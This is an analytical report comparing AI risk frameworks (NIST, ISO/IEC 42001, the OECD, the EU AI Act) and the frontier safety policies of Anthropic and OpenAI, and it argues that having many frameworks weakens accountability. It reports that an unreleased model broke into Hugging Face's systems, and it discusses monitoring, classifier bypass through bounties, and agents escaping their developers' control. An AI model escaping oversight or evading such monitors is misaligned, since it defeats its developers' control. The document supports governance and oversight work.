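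A company's duties also depend on the difference between an "incident" and a "hazard" if it has promised to report only one of them. In the definitions that the OECD reproduces, an incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm, such as an injury, a disruption of critical infrastructure or a failure to respect human rights. A hazard is an event in which the system's development, use or malfunction could plausibly lead to an incident.

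Suppose a lender discovers during final testing that its model marks down applicants with foreign-sounding names. This is a hazard, and it becomes an incident once the lender refuses somebody a loan for this reason. A lender that has promised to publish all its "incidents" could keep quiet about the test result without breaking its promise. It might even keep quiet about the refusal by arguing that the applicant's income was too low anyway. The OECD's concept of risk covers both hazards and incidents, so a company that follows its guidance has less room to make this distinction.

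### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Risk tolerance is the amount of risk an organisation is ready to bear in pursuit of its objectives. NIST lets each organisation set its own, except where a sector or profession already has limits. Even so, NIST says that development and deployment should stop if, for example, severe harms are occurring or catastrophic risks are present, but the organisation usually decides whether that point has been reached.

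ISO/IEC 42001 gives the organisation similar freedom, unless a law or a customer's contract restricts it. Companies also choose the capability thresholds in their own frontier safety policies. The OECD asks companies to rank harms by severity and likelihood, and sets no numerical limit either. However, a company's willingness to take a risk does not excuse it from helping to remedy the harm.

In the EU, legislators decide which uses to ban and which to classify as high-risk, but they do not set most of the numerical thresholds. The JRC acknowledges that standards may be unable to prescribe accuracy thresholds for every high-risk system. It wants the standards to require providers to show that the thresholds they choose are appropriate and effective. A provider may therefore choose its own limit, much as a company following NIST does, but it should have to justify that limit against criteria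 it did not write.

An overseer learns almost nothing from a company's statement that "we are within our risk tolerance" unless the company also discloses the tolerance level, who chose it and why. The statement also sounds as though the company has passed a test, even though it may have set the threshold after seeing the results.

### Attempts to agree on terms

Governments have tried to reconcile their vocabularies. NIST lists two 2024 comparisons of the AI RMF with Japan's AI Guidelines for Business, a government framework for companies that develop, provide or use AI. NIST names Japan's AI Safety Institute as the provider of both.

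The April comparison, NIST's *Crosswalk 1*, compares terminology for the characteristics of trustworthy AI. It shows that the Japanese guidelines do not define validation, privacy, explainability or interpretability and do not clearly mention resilience. The NIST column has no definition of accountability, which the Japanese guidelines describe as taking on practical and legal responsibility for AI. *Crosswalk 1* does not compare definitions of "risk".

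NIST applies its definition of safety to the system, which should not, under defined conditions, endanger life, health, property or the environment. Japan applies its definition to the business, which should not harm the lives, bodies or property of the people involved. If a warehouse robot swings its arm through a space that a worker left one second earlier, it has endangered the worker without harming anybody. The robot appears to fail NIST's definition, while its operator may still satisfy Japan's.

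NIST's *Crosswalk 2*, released in September, compares concepts. It reports "No differences noted" for 33 of its 39 topics, including safety, privacy, explainability, incidents and risk tolerance. A footnote explains that the phrase means only that the comparison identified no major conceptual differences, and that some may exist. Someone who read this second table without the footnote or the first table could easily conclude that the two frameworks were interchangeable on all these topics.

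The EU and the United States tried to align their definitions of "risk". In December 2022, the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *TTC Joint Roadmap on Evaluation and Measurement Tools for Trustworthy AI* called for compatible definitions of terms including risk, harm and risk threshold, and for a shared understanding of risk tolerance. Experts from both sides then agreed on 65 terms for the first edition of the Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence*. They left "risk", "harm" and "incident" pending because they did not want to interfere with definitions that legislators or other institutions were still settling. The second edition, issued in 2024, added 13 terms, but none of these three.

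The second edition did adopt the OECD's definition of an AI system: roughly, a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence its surroundings. According to the OECD, the EU AI Act, the AI RMF, the Council of Europe's convention on AI and a guide from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations all adopt this definition, refer to it or depart from it only slightly. Agreement is therefore possible even on a term that helps determine whether a law applies. Agreeing on a definition of "risk" is probably harder because it would also require agreement on whose losses count.

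### A credit-scoring system with two verdicts

Dhiman uses credit scoring to show how these differences affect a single system. He gives no test results, so the figures below are invented.

Suppose a lender in the EU wants to use an AI system to decide who gets a personal loan. The lender's lawyers would classify the system under the AI Act by its intended purpose. Assessing people's creditworthiness is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the system is high-risk. The lawyers don't need data on how often it makes mistakes, because an excellent system would normally receive the same classification as a poor one.

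The lender's engineers follow the AI RMF and measure the system instead. About 20,000 people who would repay a loan apply each year. The lender's old manual process wrongly refused 6% of them, and the new model refuses 4%. When staff review the borderline cases, the figure falls to 3%. The lender's tolerance is 5%, so the engineers record a modest residual risk that is within the limit.

Neither verdict is a mistake, and Dhiman's single register would include both. The lender must still meet the Act's high-risk duties once they apply, however good its test results are. But nothing in the AI RMF prevents it from telling the public, "We assessed our credit model using the NIST framework and found a low residual risk."

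Most readers would take this to mean that the system is not legally high-risk. Many would also assume that NIST, or at least somebody outside the company, had decided what counted as low. Few would guess that the model still refuses about 600 reliable borrowers a year. The 3% is uncertain, because the lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. NIST warns that measurements can oversimplify, that companies can game them, and that they can miss differences between groups. For example, an average of 3% could hide a much higher rate among recent immigrants.

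The legal label can mislead too. EU law generally gives the same "high-risk" label to competing models with the same purpose, but a reader who knows only the label might think that somebody had tested the model and found it dangerous, or that it was worse than a competitor's. The reverse error is more worrying, because a system whose purpose is not on the law's list might perform terribly, and its owner could still truthfully advertise that it was "not high-risk under the EU AI Act".

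The lender could more honestly announce that EU law treats the system as high-risk because of its purpose, and that after staff review the system wrongly refuses an estimated 3% of reliable borrowers, against a limit of 5% the lender set itself. A regulator or journalist could then ask why 5% was acceptable and whether the error rate was the same for all groups of borrowers.

### Which differences leave room for evasion

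One way to sort the differences is by whether a company could do less, or reveal less, by quietly switching from one meaning to another. It gains nothing by calling a step "scope" instead of "map". Differences like this waste time, mainly for companies that work under several frameworks and the people who check on them, and a decent glossary saves most of that time.

Risk tolerance gives companies the most discretion, because a company can make a risk acceptable by changing its own limit. The definitions of "high-risk" and "incident" give nearly as much, since each can determine whether a duty exists at all. Outsiders can more easily check whether business partners are included. A customer who knows that a company follows only the AI RMF can look up the framework's guidance on suppliers, but not the company's private tolerance for wrongful refusals. Counting good outcomes as part of risk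 probably matters least, provided that the company reports the harms separately.

The different definitions leave room for evasion, but that doesn't show that companies exploit it. Some will pick the more flattering definition simply because their staff know it. A glossary cannot solve this problem, because people reading a company's announcement still would not know which definition it had used. The company would have to publish the definition and the limit along with its verdict, and none of the voluntary frameworks can require this.

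## How the AI companies' own safety policies compare

A company with a frontier safety policy chooses its own risk tolerance, which dangers to cover, how to test for them and what to do about the results. Even so, these policies include capability thresholds, which the public frameworks lack.

### Which policies are in force

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares the policies, counts twelve companies that have published one, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. In December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed six signatories with no safety framework. Three of them were the Chinese developers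 Zhipu AI, Minimax and 01.AI. The six companies may have followed internal rules, but outsiders had no published policy to hold them to.

Anthropic's current rules are easy to find. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026, and METR's *Published company policies* still listed it as the latest in mid-November. It was the fifth version that year. Anthropic keeps the old versions online, mostly with the changes marked, so readers can trace what changed, though this takes patience.

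OpenAI's rules are harder to determine because two documents cover them. Its thresholds are in the *Preparedness Framework*, whose second version dates from April 2025. In May 2026 the company added the *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how its practices meet California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the *Preparedness Framework* "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

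Less than three months later, OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) gives two reasons. OpenAI had concluded that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached a critical level of hacking ability, and another unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the framework dated from December 2023 and that OpenAI acknowledged it no longer fitted the systems the company was building.

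OpenAI kept using the framework in the meantime, and on 1 September it classified Astra under the old thresholds in *Path to Astra*. At the end of that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described some early guidelines for training runs and mentioned a framework being prepared to codify them. On 18 November, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which covers safeguards during research, internal use and public release.

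Some of the November safeguards are concrete. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, reports that OpenAI trains its models without an internet connection and halts the work automatically if its monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI can also stop a model's output in research jobs within 35 seconds of an instruction, which an inspector with access could time. But OpenAI arranges the November document by stage of development, not by type of danger, so the April 2025 framework is still the better guide to how much ability in biology OpenAI considers too dangerous.

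### The structure they share

A company that follows one of these policies goes through five steps:

1. Name a danger, such as biological weapons.
2. Set a capability threshold for it.
3. Test whether a model has reached the threshold.
4. Add safeguards if it has, or soon will.
5. Decide whether to go on training the model, or to release it.

The safeguards are mainly of two kinds. The first limits what users can get out of the model. For example, a company might run classifiers, separate programs that screen questions and answers and block the dangerous ones. The second protects the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model on their own computers without the classifiers, so even good screening offers little protection if the weights are poorly secured.

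The main advantage of this structure is that the company commits early, when no customers are waiting for a finished product and it is easier to agree that a dangerous model needs strong protection. But the commitment can weaken at any of the five steps. A company with a precise threshold but no fixed test can still dispute whether its model has crossed the threshold, and even a company with an excellent test can decide that modest safeguards are enough.

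Accountability was originally the least developed part of the policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), an earlier edition, noted that companies typically planned to test models during training and both before and after deployment. The three policies it summarised expressed only "intentions to explore" oversight by third parties or boards.

### Two policies on biological weapons

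Anthropic and OpenAI both treat biological and chemical weapons together, and both have a lower and a higher threshold for them.

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | "Non-novel chemical/biological weapons production": the model significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and deploy, weapons that could be catastrophic | "High": the model gives novices meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, in creating known threats |
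| Higher threshold | "Novel chemical/biological weapons production": the model can replace the rare specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon | "Critical": the model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole production process without people |
| Test | No fixed test; Anthropic presents its evidence in a Risk Report every three to six months | No details of the tests in the framework |
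| Safeguards at the lower threshold | Classifiers, access controls, attempts to break the safeguards, and security measures | Security controls, plus safeguards against misuse before outside release |
| Safeguards at the higher threshold | Protections at least as strong, covering more uses; advice to policymakers | Safeguards during development as well as deployment |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group |
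| Outside check | Compulsory only in limited circumstances, which don't include crossing either of these thresholds | Four organisations began pilot assessments inside the company in November 2026 |

The lower thresholds look very similar because both concern somebody with some technical training but no rare expertise, but differences in their wording could matter. Anthropic's threshold covers both making or obtaining a weapon and deploying it, while OpenAI's covers only creating one. A model that could guide a biology graduate through growing a known pathogen but gave useless advice on how to spread it would probably cross OpenAI's threshold and might not cross Anthropic's. A model that helped the graduate steal a finished weapon and release it might cross only Anthropic's. In IR 8477's terms, the two thresholds intersect, meaning that they overlap but each covers cases the other doesn't.

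OpenAI compares the help a model gives with that of the tools available in 2021. Similarly, for its higher threshold, Anthropic suggests a comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed date is a sensible precaution because if a company compared each new model with whatever was already on the market, every release might appear to add very little, even as the total help available to a terrorist kept growing.

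The higher thresholds differ more. Anthropic's concerns a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, working on a weapon with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic asks whether the model could replace one of perhaps a few hundred specialists in the world. OpenAI asks what the model could do for an expert, but a model can also reach "Critical" through automation alone. A model that could run a laboratory by itself and produce an existing, regulated pathogen would meet OpenAI's definition, but perhaps not Anthropic's, because the pathogen would not be new.

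Anthropic's definition is also recent. The company revised this threshold in May 2026 "to better track the threat model of concern" (Anthropic, 2026). The change may be an improvement, but readers can't tell from this explanation whether the new threshold is easier or harder to reach.

#### What counts as crossing a threshold

Suppose a company asks 100 biology graduates to complete a harmless procedure that resembles part of making a weapon. Of the 50 who use its model, 20 succeed, compared with 12 of the 50 who use only the internet. Scientists could disagree about whether the model helped "significantly" or "meaningfully". One might point out that the success rate was two thirds higher with the model, and another that most of the graduates failed either way and that a real weapon would take many more steps. Neither company's policy contains a number that would settle the disagreement.

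Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot give highly specific detail in advance about which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. When it dropped prespecified tests in 2024, it argued that they could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. These are good reasons, since a test written in 2023 would probably be of little use for assessing a model built in 2026. But as a result, the company chooses the test, runs it and interprets the score, and outsiders cannot predict from the policy what score would lead to stronger safeguards.

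*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary posted on an online AI forum, finds the same gap in the April 2025 version, which does not discuss the details of OpenAI's capability tests.

#### What the companies promise to do

OpenAI makes the more categorical promise about release. It commits not to deploy a model that has reached a High threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks, and for a model that reaches a Critical threshold, it applies the same condition to development as well. The strength of this commitment depends on what counts as sufficient, which OpenAI decides.

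Anthropic describes its methods in more detail but makes less absolute promises about outcomes. At the lower threshold, it promises classifiers at least as robust as the first ones it built for this purpose, controls on which trusted users may bypass them, rewards for people who find ways around them, and security measures. It says it may change the details but will keep the protection at least as strong.

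The table in which Anthropic sets this out has separate columns for what the company plans to do and what it recommends for the whole industry. For the lower threshold, Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation continuously, though it gives no guarantee. For the higher one, it recommends that a developer make a strong argument that its model would not significantly help even well-resourced attackers, which would probably require security at about level 4 on a scale devised by the think tank RAND. Anthropic's own plan for that threshold mentions neither the argument nor the RAND level, so quoting the recommendation as the company's promise would make its policy sound stricter than it is. The company says it cannot commit unilaterally to the industry-wide recommendations because a cautious developer might fall behind careless rivals.

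OpenAI's April 2025 framework had a different gap. According to the forum commentary, it did not yet specify how OpenAI would respond if a model reached a Critical threshold. In September 2026, OpenAI classified Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, the first model it had placed at that level, and set out the required safeguards in the same document that announced the classification. A company loses much of the benefit of deciding in advance if it writes the rules when it already has the model.

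#### Who decides

At both companies, executives make the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, judge whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment should go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board. The board and the trust must approve a Risk Report only if the decision relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the risks other developers already impose.

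OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders from different departments, recommends safeguards. Senior leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees the process.

These arrangements do well on one test of accountability because an outsider can name the people responsible. In that respect they are better than those of a company that follows ISO/IEC 42001 but doesn't disclose who approved a release. But the people who decide are also responsible for the company's revenue, and the policies give nobody outside the company a veto.

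### What outsiders have been able to check

Anthropic promises to "work toward" regular, public review of its Risk Reports by outside experts. It requires a full review only when the report both covers a model that Anthropic has concluded is past its threshold for automating AI research and leaves out so much in its public version that readers can't judge the conclusions. A model could cross both biological thresholds without triggering the requirement.

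The trust can also ask for a review, but according to thezvi's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, it had not done so for the August 2026 report. Separately, Anthropic commissions a third-party review about once a year, which covers whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its judgements were right. For example, the reviewer could confirm that Anthropic published its biological risk assessment on time without evaluating the biology in it.

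METR's outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports concern automated AI research, not weapons. *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* covers the February 2026 report. In it, METR concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the August report. METR had extensive non-public data for this second review, and agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. If specialists with that much access can disagree with the company about a threshold, a customer who has only the published policy has little chance of determining whether a model has crossed it.

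On biology, Anthropic itself disclosed the most revealing problem. The ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes a gap in the company's classifiers that lasted eleven months before Anthropic noticed it. Anthropic then raised its past assessment of the risk from non-novel weapons, though still to no higher than "low". The episode counts in favour of Risk Reports, since without them the public might never have heard about the gap. It also shows the limits of comparing policies by their text, because a reader could not have discovered the gap from Anthropic's written commitments on classifiers.

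Anthropic has also set itself a goal that is easier to check. It wanted an internal method for getting past its chemical and biological classifiers that would match or beat all the participants in its bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that it reached the goal in October, ahead of its target of January 2027, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run between April and September. Anthropic is still judging its own work, but a reviewer with access to the findings could more easily check whether it had matched or beaten hundreds of paid outsiders by a set date than whether it had kept a promise of strong safeguards.

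OpenAI also announced in November 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that outside evaluators from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess its alignment work, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company, under rules on conflicts of interest and publication. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that his company has also started working with embedded evaluators, and he proposes a law requiring them. Google and Meta have less recent experience of this kind, at least in public, but both joined Anthropic and OpenAI in METR's early 2026 pilot on the risk of AI agents escaping their developers' control, described in *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

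Embedded assessors could do much more than people who only read a policy, because they can look at test results and ask follow-up questions. Whether they make the companies accountable will depend on what they are allowed to publish and what happens when they find a fault.

### How the policies fit with NIST and ISO

The five steps correspond roughly to parts of the public frameworks.

| Step in a company's policy | AI RMF | ISO/IEC 42001 | Main difference |
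|---|---|---|---|
| Name a danger | Map | Clause 6.1 | The companies select a few catastrophic dangers; the public frameworks cover harms of any size |
| Set a threshold | Risk tolerance | Clause 6.1 | The public frameworks don't name a dangerous ability |
| Test | Measure | Clause 8.2; A.6.2.4 | The companies ask mainly what a model could do, while NIST also asks how reliably and fairly it works |
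| Add safeguards | Manage | Clauses 6.1.3 and 8.3 | The companies describe particular protections, such as classifiers |
| Decide | Manage 1.1 | Clause 5.1 | The companies name who makes the final decision |
| Review the process | Govern | Clause 9 | ISO's standard offers certification by an outside auditor |

Nearly all these pairs would count as "intersecting". The entry on thresholds matters most. NIST leaves organisations to recognise a catastrophic risk themselves, whereas a frontier safety policy at least describes one. An overseer can ask Anthropic whether its latest model could replace a leading weapons scientist, and the company has committed to discussing in its Risk Reports whether it has crossed that threshold. A company that had promised only to "map" and "manage" its risks could answer the same question by describing its procedures.

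The companies' policies leave out most of the harms that AI does to ordinary people. OpenAI's framework has three main categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Anthropic says its policy concentrates on catastrophic risks, and that its usage policy and its research on social effects deal with other concerns. So if a bank built a loan system on either company's model and the system refused reliable borrowers because of their foreign-sounding names, neither policy would do much to help those borrowers. Nor does either policy have a real equivalent to the OECD's expectation that companies help to remedy harm. Anthropic's policy mentions personal privacy, but as one of the reasons the company may redact a Risk Report.

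A frontier safety policy can reasonably cover catastrophic risks such as pandemics and leave out matters such as lending. Its narrow scope becomes a problem when a company offers the policy as evidence that it manages AI risk in general, or when a customer assumes that a well-known policy on catastrophic risk also covers smaller risks.

A crosswalk would make that mistake less likely. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is a partial one, linking the company's practices to legal requirements in California and the EU. But OpenAI wrote it to show how it complies with those laws, not to help a buyer compare OpenAI with a supplier that follows the AI RMF or holds an ISO certificate. Without that comparison, the buyer has to match the documents unaided, and may count the same test twice or overlook a subject that none of them covers.

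The lack of a detailed mapping also makes it easy to misjudge how much assurance a certificate provides. If an AI developer holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and publishes a frontier safety policy, a customer might reasonably assume that the auditor checked the policy. That depends on whether the company included the policy in the management system being audited. A company could also run its management system perfectly and still set a threshold that is far too high.

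### Could an outsider tell which policy is stricter?

An outsider can compare the companies' policies on individual points. Anthropic gives more detail than OpenAI about its safeguards against biological misuse, its Risk Reports and its channels for employees who want to report a breach. OpenAI has the firmer written rule against deploying a model before reducing its risks. Zhipu AI had no published policy in late 2025, so the public had less to judge it by than it had for Anthropic or OpenAI.

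Ranking the policies overall is much harder because the answer depends on the case. For the model that helps a graduate grow a known pathogen but not spread it, OpenAI's policy seems stricter, since the model would probably reach OpenAI's threshold before Anthropic's. If both companies agreed that a model had crossed their lower thresholds, Anthropic's policy would make it clearer which protections would follow. For a model that could help a well-funded team design a new pathogen, OpenAI promises "sufficient" safeguards without specifying them, while Anthropic promises specific safeguards that may fall short of its own advice to the industry. Careful readers of both policies could reasonably disagree about which promise is better.

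A company's public statements about how it applies its safety policy can be hard to interpret. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) compares two documents that Anthropic issued a day apart in November 2026. In a filing for investors, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, based on what it expected from future models. In the technical report on its newest model, it said it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the first is about the company's progress and the second is about a single model. But outside review becomes compulsory only for a report on a *model* past this threshold, so it is unclear whether the investor filing brought that requirement any closer to taking effect.

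Constantin reports that before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped, because it had underestimated what the model could do. Safeguards that depend on a capability threshold fail when a company makes this mistake. OpenAI has since required monitoring during reinforcement learning on its most capable models, which takes roughly 20% more computing. That figure is probably better evidence of how seriously the company takes the risk than the word "sufficiently" in a policy, and companies could publish more numbers like it.

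The most useful comparison would apply both policies to the same evidence. An independent laboratory could run the same biological tests on both companies' models, and each company could then state which of its thresholds the results met and which safeguards its policy therefore required. If one company had to add protection at a score the other considered harmless, outsiders would finally have a good reason to call the first company's policy stricter, at least on biology.

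## The case that many frameworks weaken accountability

People who think that many frameworks weaken accountability argue that an organisation can pick whichever one suits it, and that outsiders will rarely notice the difference. They reason that if careful readers cannot agree on which of two published safety policies is stricter, most customers have little hope of ranking a dozen frameworks.

### Ethics shopping

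*Translating Principles into Practices of Digital Ethics* (Floridi, 2019) warned of a "market of principles and values" after more than 70 sets of recommendations on the ethics of AI had appeared within two years. *Ethics as an escape from regulation* (Wagner, 2018) had already used the term "ethics-shopping". Floridi defined it as choosing, adapting or revising principles from the many on offer to justify what an organisation already does, instead of changing its behaviour to meet a public standard.

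Floridi describes organisations choosing a framework to fit what they already do. For example, a lender whose existing credit model wrongly refuses 6% of reliable borrowers could look for a framework that sets no limit on wrongful refusals. It could then truthfully claim to follow that framework, but the borrowers would be no better off.

Floridi uses "bluewashing" to mean misleading claims and superficial measures that make an organisation look more ethical than it is. He points out that this combines easily with shopping for principles, since a company can choose principles that fit its current practice and then publicise them as widely as possible. Framework shopping is roughly this combination.

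Floridi thinks that having many frameworks can weaken accountability even when they mostly agree. He and his colleagues found that much of the variety was in the wording rather than the content, so companies may have little to gain from choosing among them. But he thinks loose and repetitive wording makes the problem worse, because each organisation can interpret the same principle in its own way, which makes companies harder to compare and so harder to hold to account. The different meanings of "risk" and "incident" suggest that he is right.

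### Forum shopping

Scholars of international relations have studied a similar problem among governments. Alter and Meunier's *The Politics of International Regime Complexity* (2009) defines forum shopping as selecting the international venue most likely to give a favourable decision. Governments can do this because many international bodies overlap and none has authority over the others.

Election monitoring is a good example, because a government must invite the observers who will judge it. In a paper for *The Politics of International Regime Complexity Symposium* (Alter, Meunier and colleagues, 2007), Judith Kelley describes how Kenya's government invited the Commonwealth Secretariat in 1992, expecting it to be sympathetic, and refused two American organisations. After Zimbabwe's 2002 election, a government-controlled newspaper counted 24 observer teams that approved of the vote and nine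 that condemned it, and told the minority to submit to the majority.

A company that wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate chooses its own auditor. Schiff (2026), in *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations*, suspects that companies and even auditors have some incentive to prefer lower and simpler standards. He thinks this would be short-sighted, because a certificate that everyone can get gives customers no information.

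The comparison with elections also gives some reason to doubt that shopping often succeeds. Of the 577 monitoring missions between 1980 and 2004 in Kelley's data, only 22 endorsed an election that another organisation had denounced, and 34 more gave an ambiguous verdict on such an election. Alter and Meunier report a colleague's suggestion that opportunities for forum shopping may be rarer than scholars imagine.

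### Governance arbitrage

The newest version of the argument is that companies can move to avoid rules. In United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (2026), Tshilidzi Marwala compares AI developers to merchants who avoided a king's tax by docking a few miles along the coast. He writes that the three layers of AI governance (international frameworks, national rules and industry standards) often develop separately and fit together badly. A developer that finds one country's safety audits too burdensome may move its work to a country with fewer. Avoiding safety rules then gives a company a competitive advantage, and Marwala fears a "regulatory race to the bottom".

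He names no company that has moved for this reason, so his article is an argument about incentives. It is also mainly about laws, which a company can escape only by relocating. Replacing a voluntary framework is much easier because the company doesn't have to move its staff or computers. Most new frameworks are voluntary. *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) counts 197 AI-related frameworks approved between November 2023 and September 2025, of which 150 were non-binding.

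Arbitrage is possible even under a single law. The EU's AI Act provides for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies develop and test AI systems supervised by a national authority. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) predicts that providers will exploit differences between the national schemes when choosing which one to approach.

### How each kind of evasion works

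Having many frameworks might also weaken accountability in ways other than shopping. Not all of these require bad intentions, and each undermines a different one of the four tests.

#### Choosing the lenient framework

A company that chooses a lenient framework over a demanding certificate avoids the consequences of failing to get the certificate. If it had applied and failed, its customers might have found out and gone elsewhere.

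Even a company acting in good faith may choose a framework because it is easy. Schiff expects organisations that are short of time to follow whichever standard is simplest, most popular or most legally binding, which may not be the best one. This argument shows that companies have a reason to choose the easiest framework, but not how often they do.

#### Combining the easy parts

A company can also take the convenient parts of several frameworks, which leaves outsiders unsure which standard applies. Our lender might adopt an AI policy and keep event logs, as ISO/IEC 42001 suggests, and set its own risk tolerance, as NIST allows. It might borrow the OECD's language about respecting people but leave out the expectation that companies help to remedy harm. It could then announce that its programme "draws on NIST, ISO and the OECD".

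All of this is true, but no published document contains the standard the lender has adopted. In one respect this is worse than choosing a single lenient framework, because a customer could read that framework and see how little it required.

In the symposium by Alter and colleagues, Daniel Drezner argues more generally that rules help restrain powerful states partly because they act as focal points. Everyone expects everyone else to follow them, so departures are easy to spot. But focal points have to be rare to work, and each additional set of rules makes the existing ones less prominent. By the same reasoning, if the whole industry used one framework, people would ask a company why it had left out the section on remedies, but when there are dozens to choose from, the omission looks like an ordinary choice.

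#### Spreading responsibility

Many frameworks can also make it unclear who is responsible. Alter and Meunier conclude that overlapping international bodies make it harder to tell which one is responsible for an issue, which can undermine accountability. Floridi describes "ethics shirking", a related temptation for people to do less of their ethical work when they think they can shift the responsibility elsewhere.

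This can happen inside a single company. Schiff describes a risk team that adopts the AI RMF, ethics staff who prefer a standard on human well-being, and data scientists who use narrow technical tests for bias. If the lender's model then marks down applicants with foreign-sounding names, each group can show that it followed its own framework. Outside the company, a bank examiner may assume that the data protection authority is handling the problem, while the authority assumes the examiner is.

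In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) compared public reports of 480 AI incidents from 2020 to 2026 with nine provisions from the EU AI Act, the AI RMF and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. They classed 47 incidents (9.8%) as failing under at least two of the three, and concluded that having several sets of rules "does not function as a safety net by default".

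This is weak evidence. The researchers used automated searches for keywords such as "recall" and "investigation", so a company that monitored its system carefully could count as a failure if no report mentioned the monitoring. Most of the AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet, and the AI RMF is voluntary. The small overlap could also support the opposite conclusion, that each set of rules catches failures the others miss. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge that each framework captures something partly distinct.

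They also report that journalists, users, researchers, regulators or litigants discovered 456 of the 480 incidents, while the companies' own monitoring found only 24. The true share for internal monitoring is probably higher, because companies can fix a problem quietly and keep it out of a public database. Still, if outsiders find most of the failures that become public, it matters a good deal whether they know whom to complain to.

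#### Exhausting overseers and small organisations

Finally, overseers may be unable to judge anyone's conduct because they have too much to read. At half an hour per measure, one person would need about seven months of full-time work to check a single company against all 2,206 measures in the MIT database. An overseer would realistically check only some of them, but choosing which ones also takes time and expertise.

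Schiff analysed a catalogue of more than 500 AI standards, some of them different versions of the same document. The professional body IEEE alone has more than a dozen projects in one series on ethics, and it offers no tool for choosing between them. Each of these standards refers to others, some of which an organisation must follow to comply, and those refer to still more. Schiff thinks many organisations probably do not follow the whole chain.

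The burden of many frameworks falls most heavily on those with fewer resources. Marwala observes that large technology firms can hire lawyers and compliance specialists to handle dozens of sets of rules, while start-ups often cannot. Drezner similarly argues that complexity favours powerful states because they have more legal and technical experts. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) note in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* that simultaneous meetings around the world are expensive for civil society to attend.

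A small company that cannot keep up with many frameworks may download a template, fill in its name and file the result. A large company may send its critics 300 pages of documents prepared under six frameworks. The small company misleads people because it lacks time, and the large one may be sincere, but in both cases the overseer receives a lot of paperwork and learns very little about what the AI system does.

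### When the lenient framework pays

A simple model with invented numbers shows when a company gains by choosing a lenient framework over a strict one. Suppose a company earns a badge by following either framework, and a badge its customers trust is worth 12. The strict framework costs 10 to follow and the lenient one costs 3.

| What customers think the lenient badge is worth | Gain from the strict framework | Gain from the lenient framework | Better choice |
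|---|---|---|---|
| 12, because they cannot tell the badges apart | 12 − 10 = 2 | 12 − 3 = 9 | Lenient |
| 5 | 12 − 10 = 2 | 5 − 3 = 2 | Equal |
| 4 | 12 − 10 = 2 | 4 − 3 = 1 | Strict |

The strict framework costs 7 more, so it is worth choosing only if customers value its badge at least 7 more than the other's. Every row of the table has the same two frameworks at the same costs, and the rows differ only in whether customers can tell them apart. Framework shopping therefore depends on overseers being unable to tell the frameworks apart.

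A few well-informed customers may not be enough to make a company choose the strict framework. Suppose that well-informed customers value the lenient badge at 4 and the rest still value it at 12. If half of the customers are well informed, the lenient badge is worth 8 on average and the company gains 5 by choosing it. The strict framework becomes the better choice only when more than seven in eight customers are well informed. A hospital with its own AI specialists might recognize that a badge is lenient without doing much to protect the hospitals that have none.

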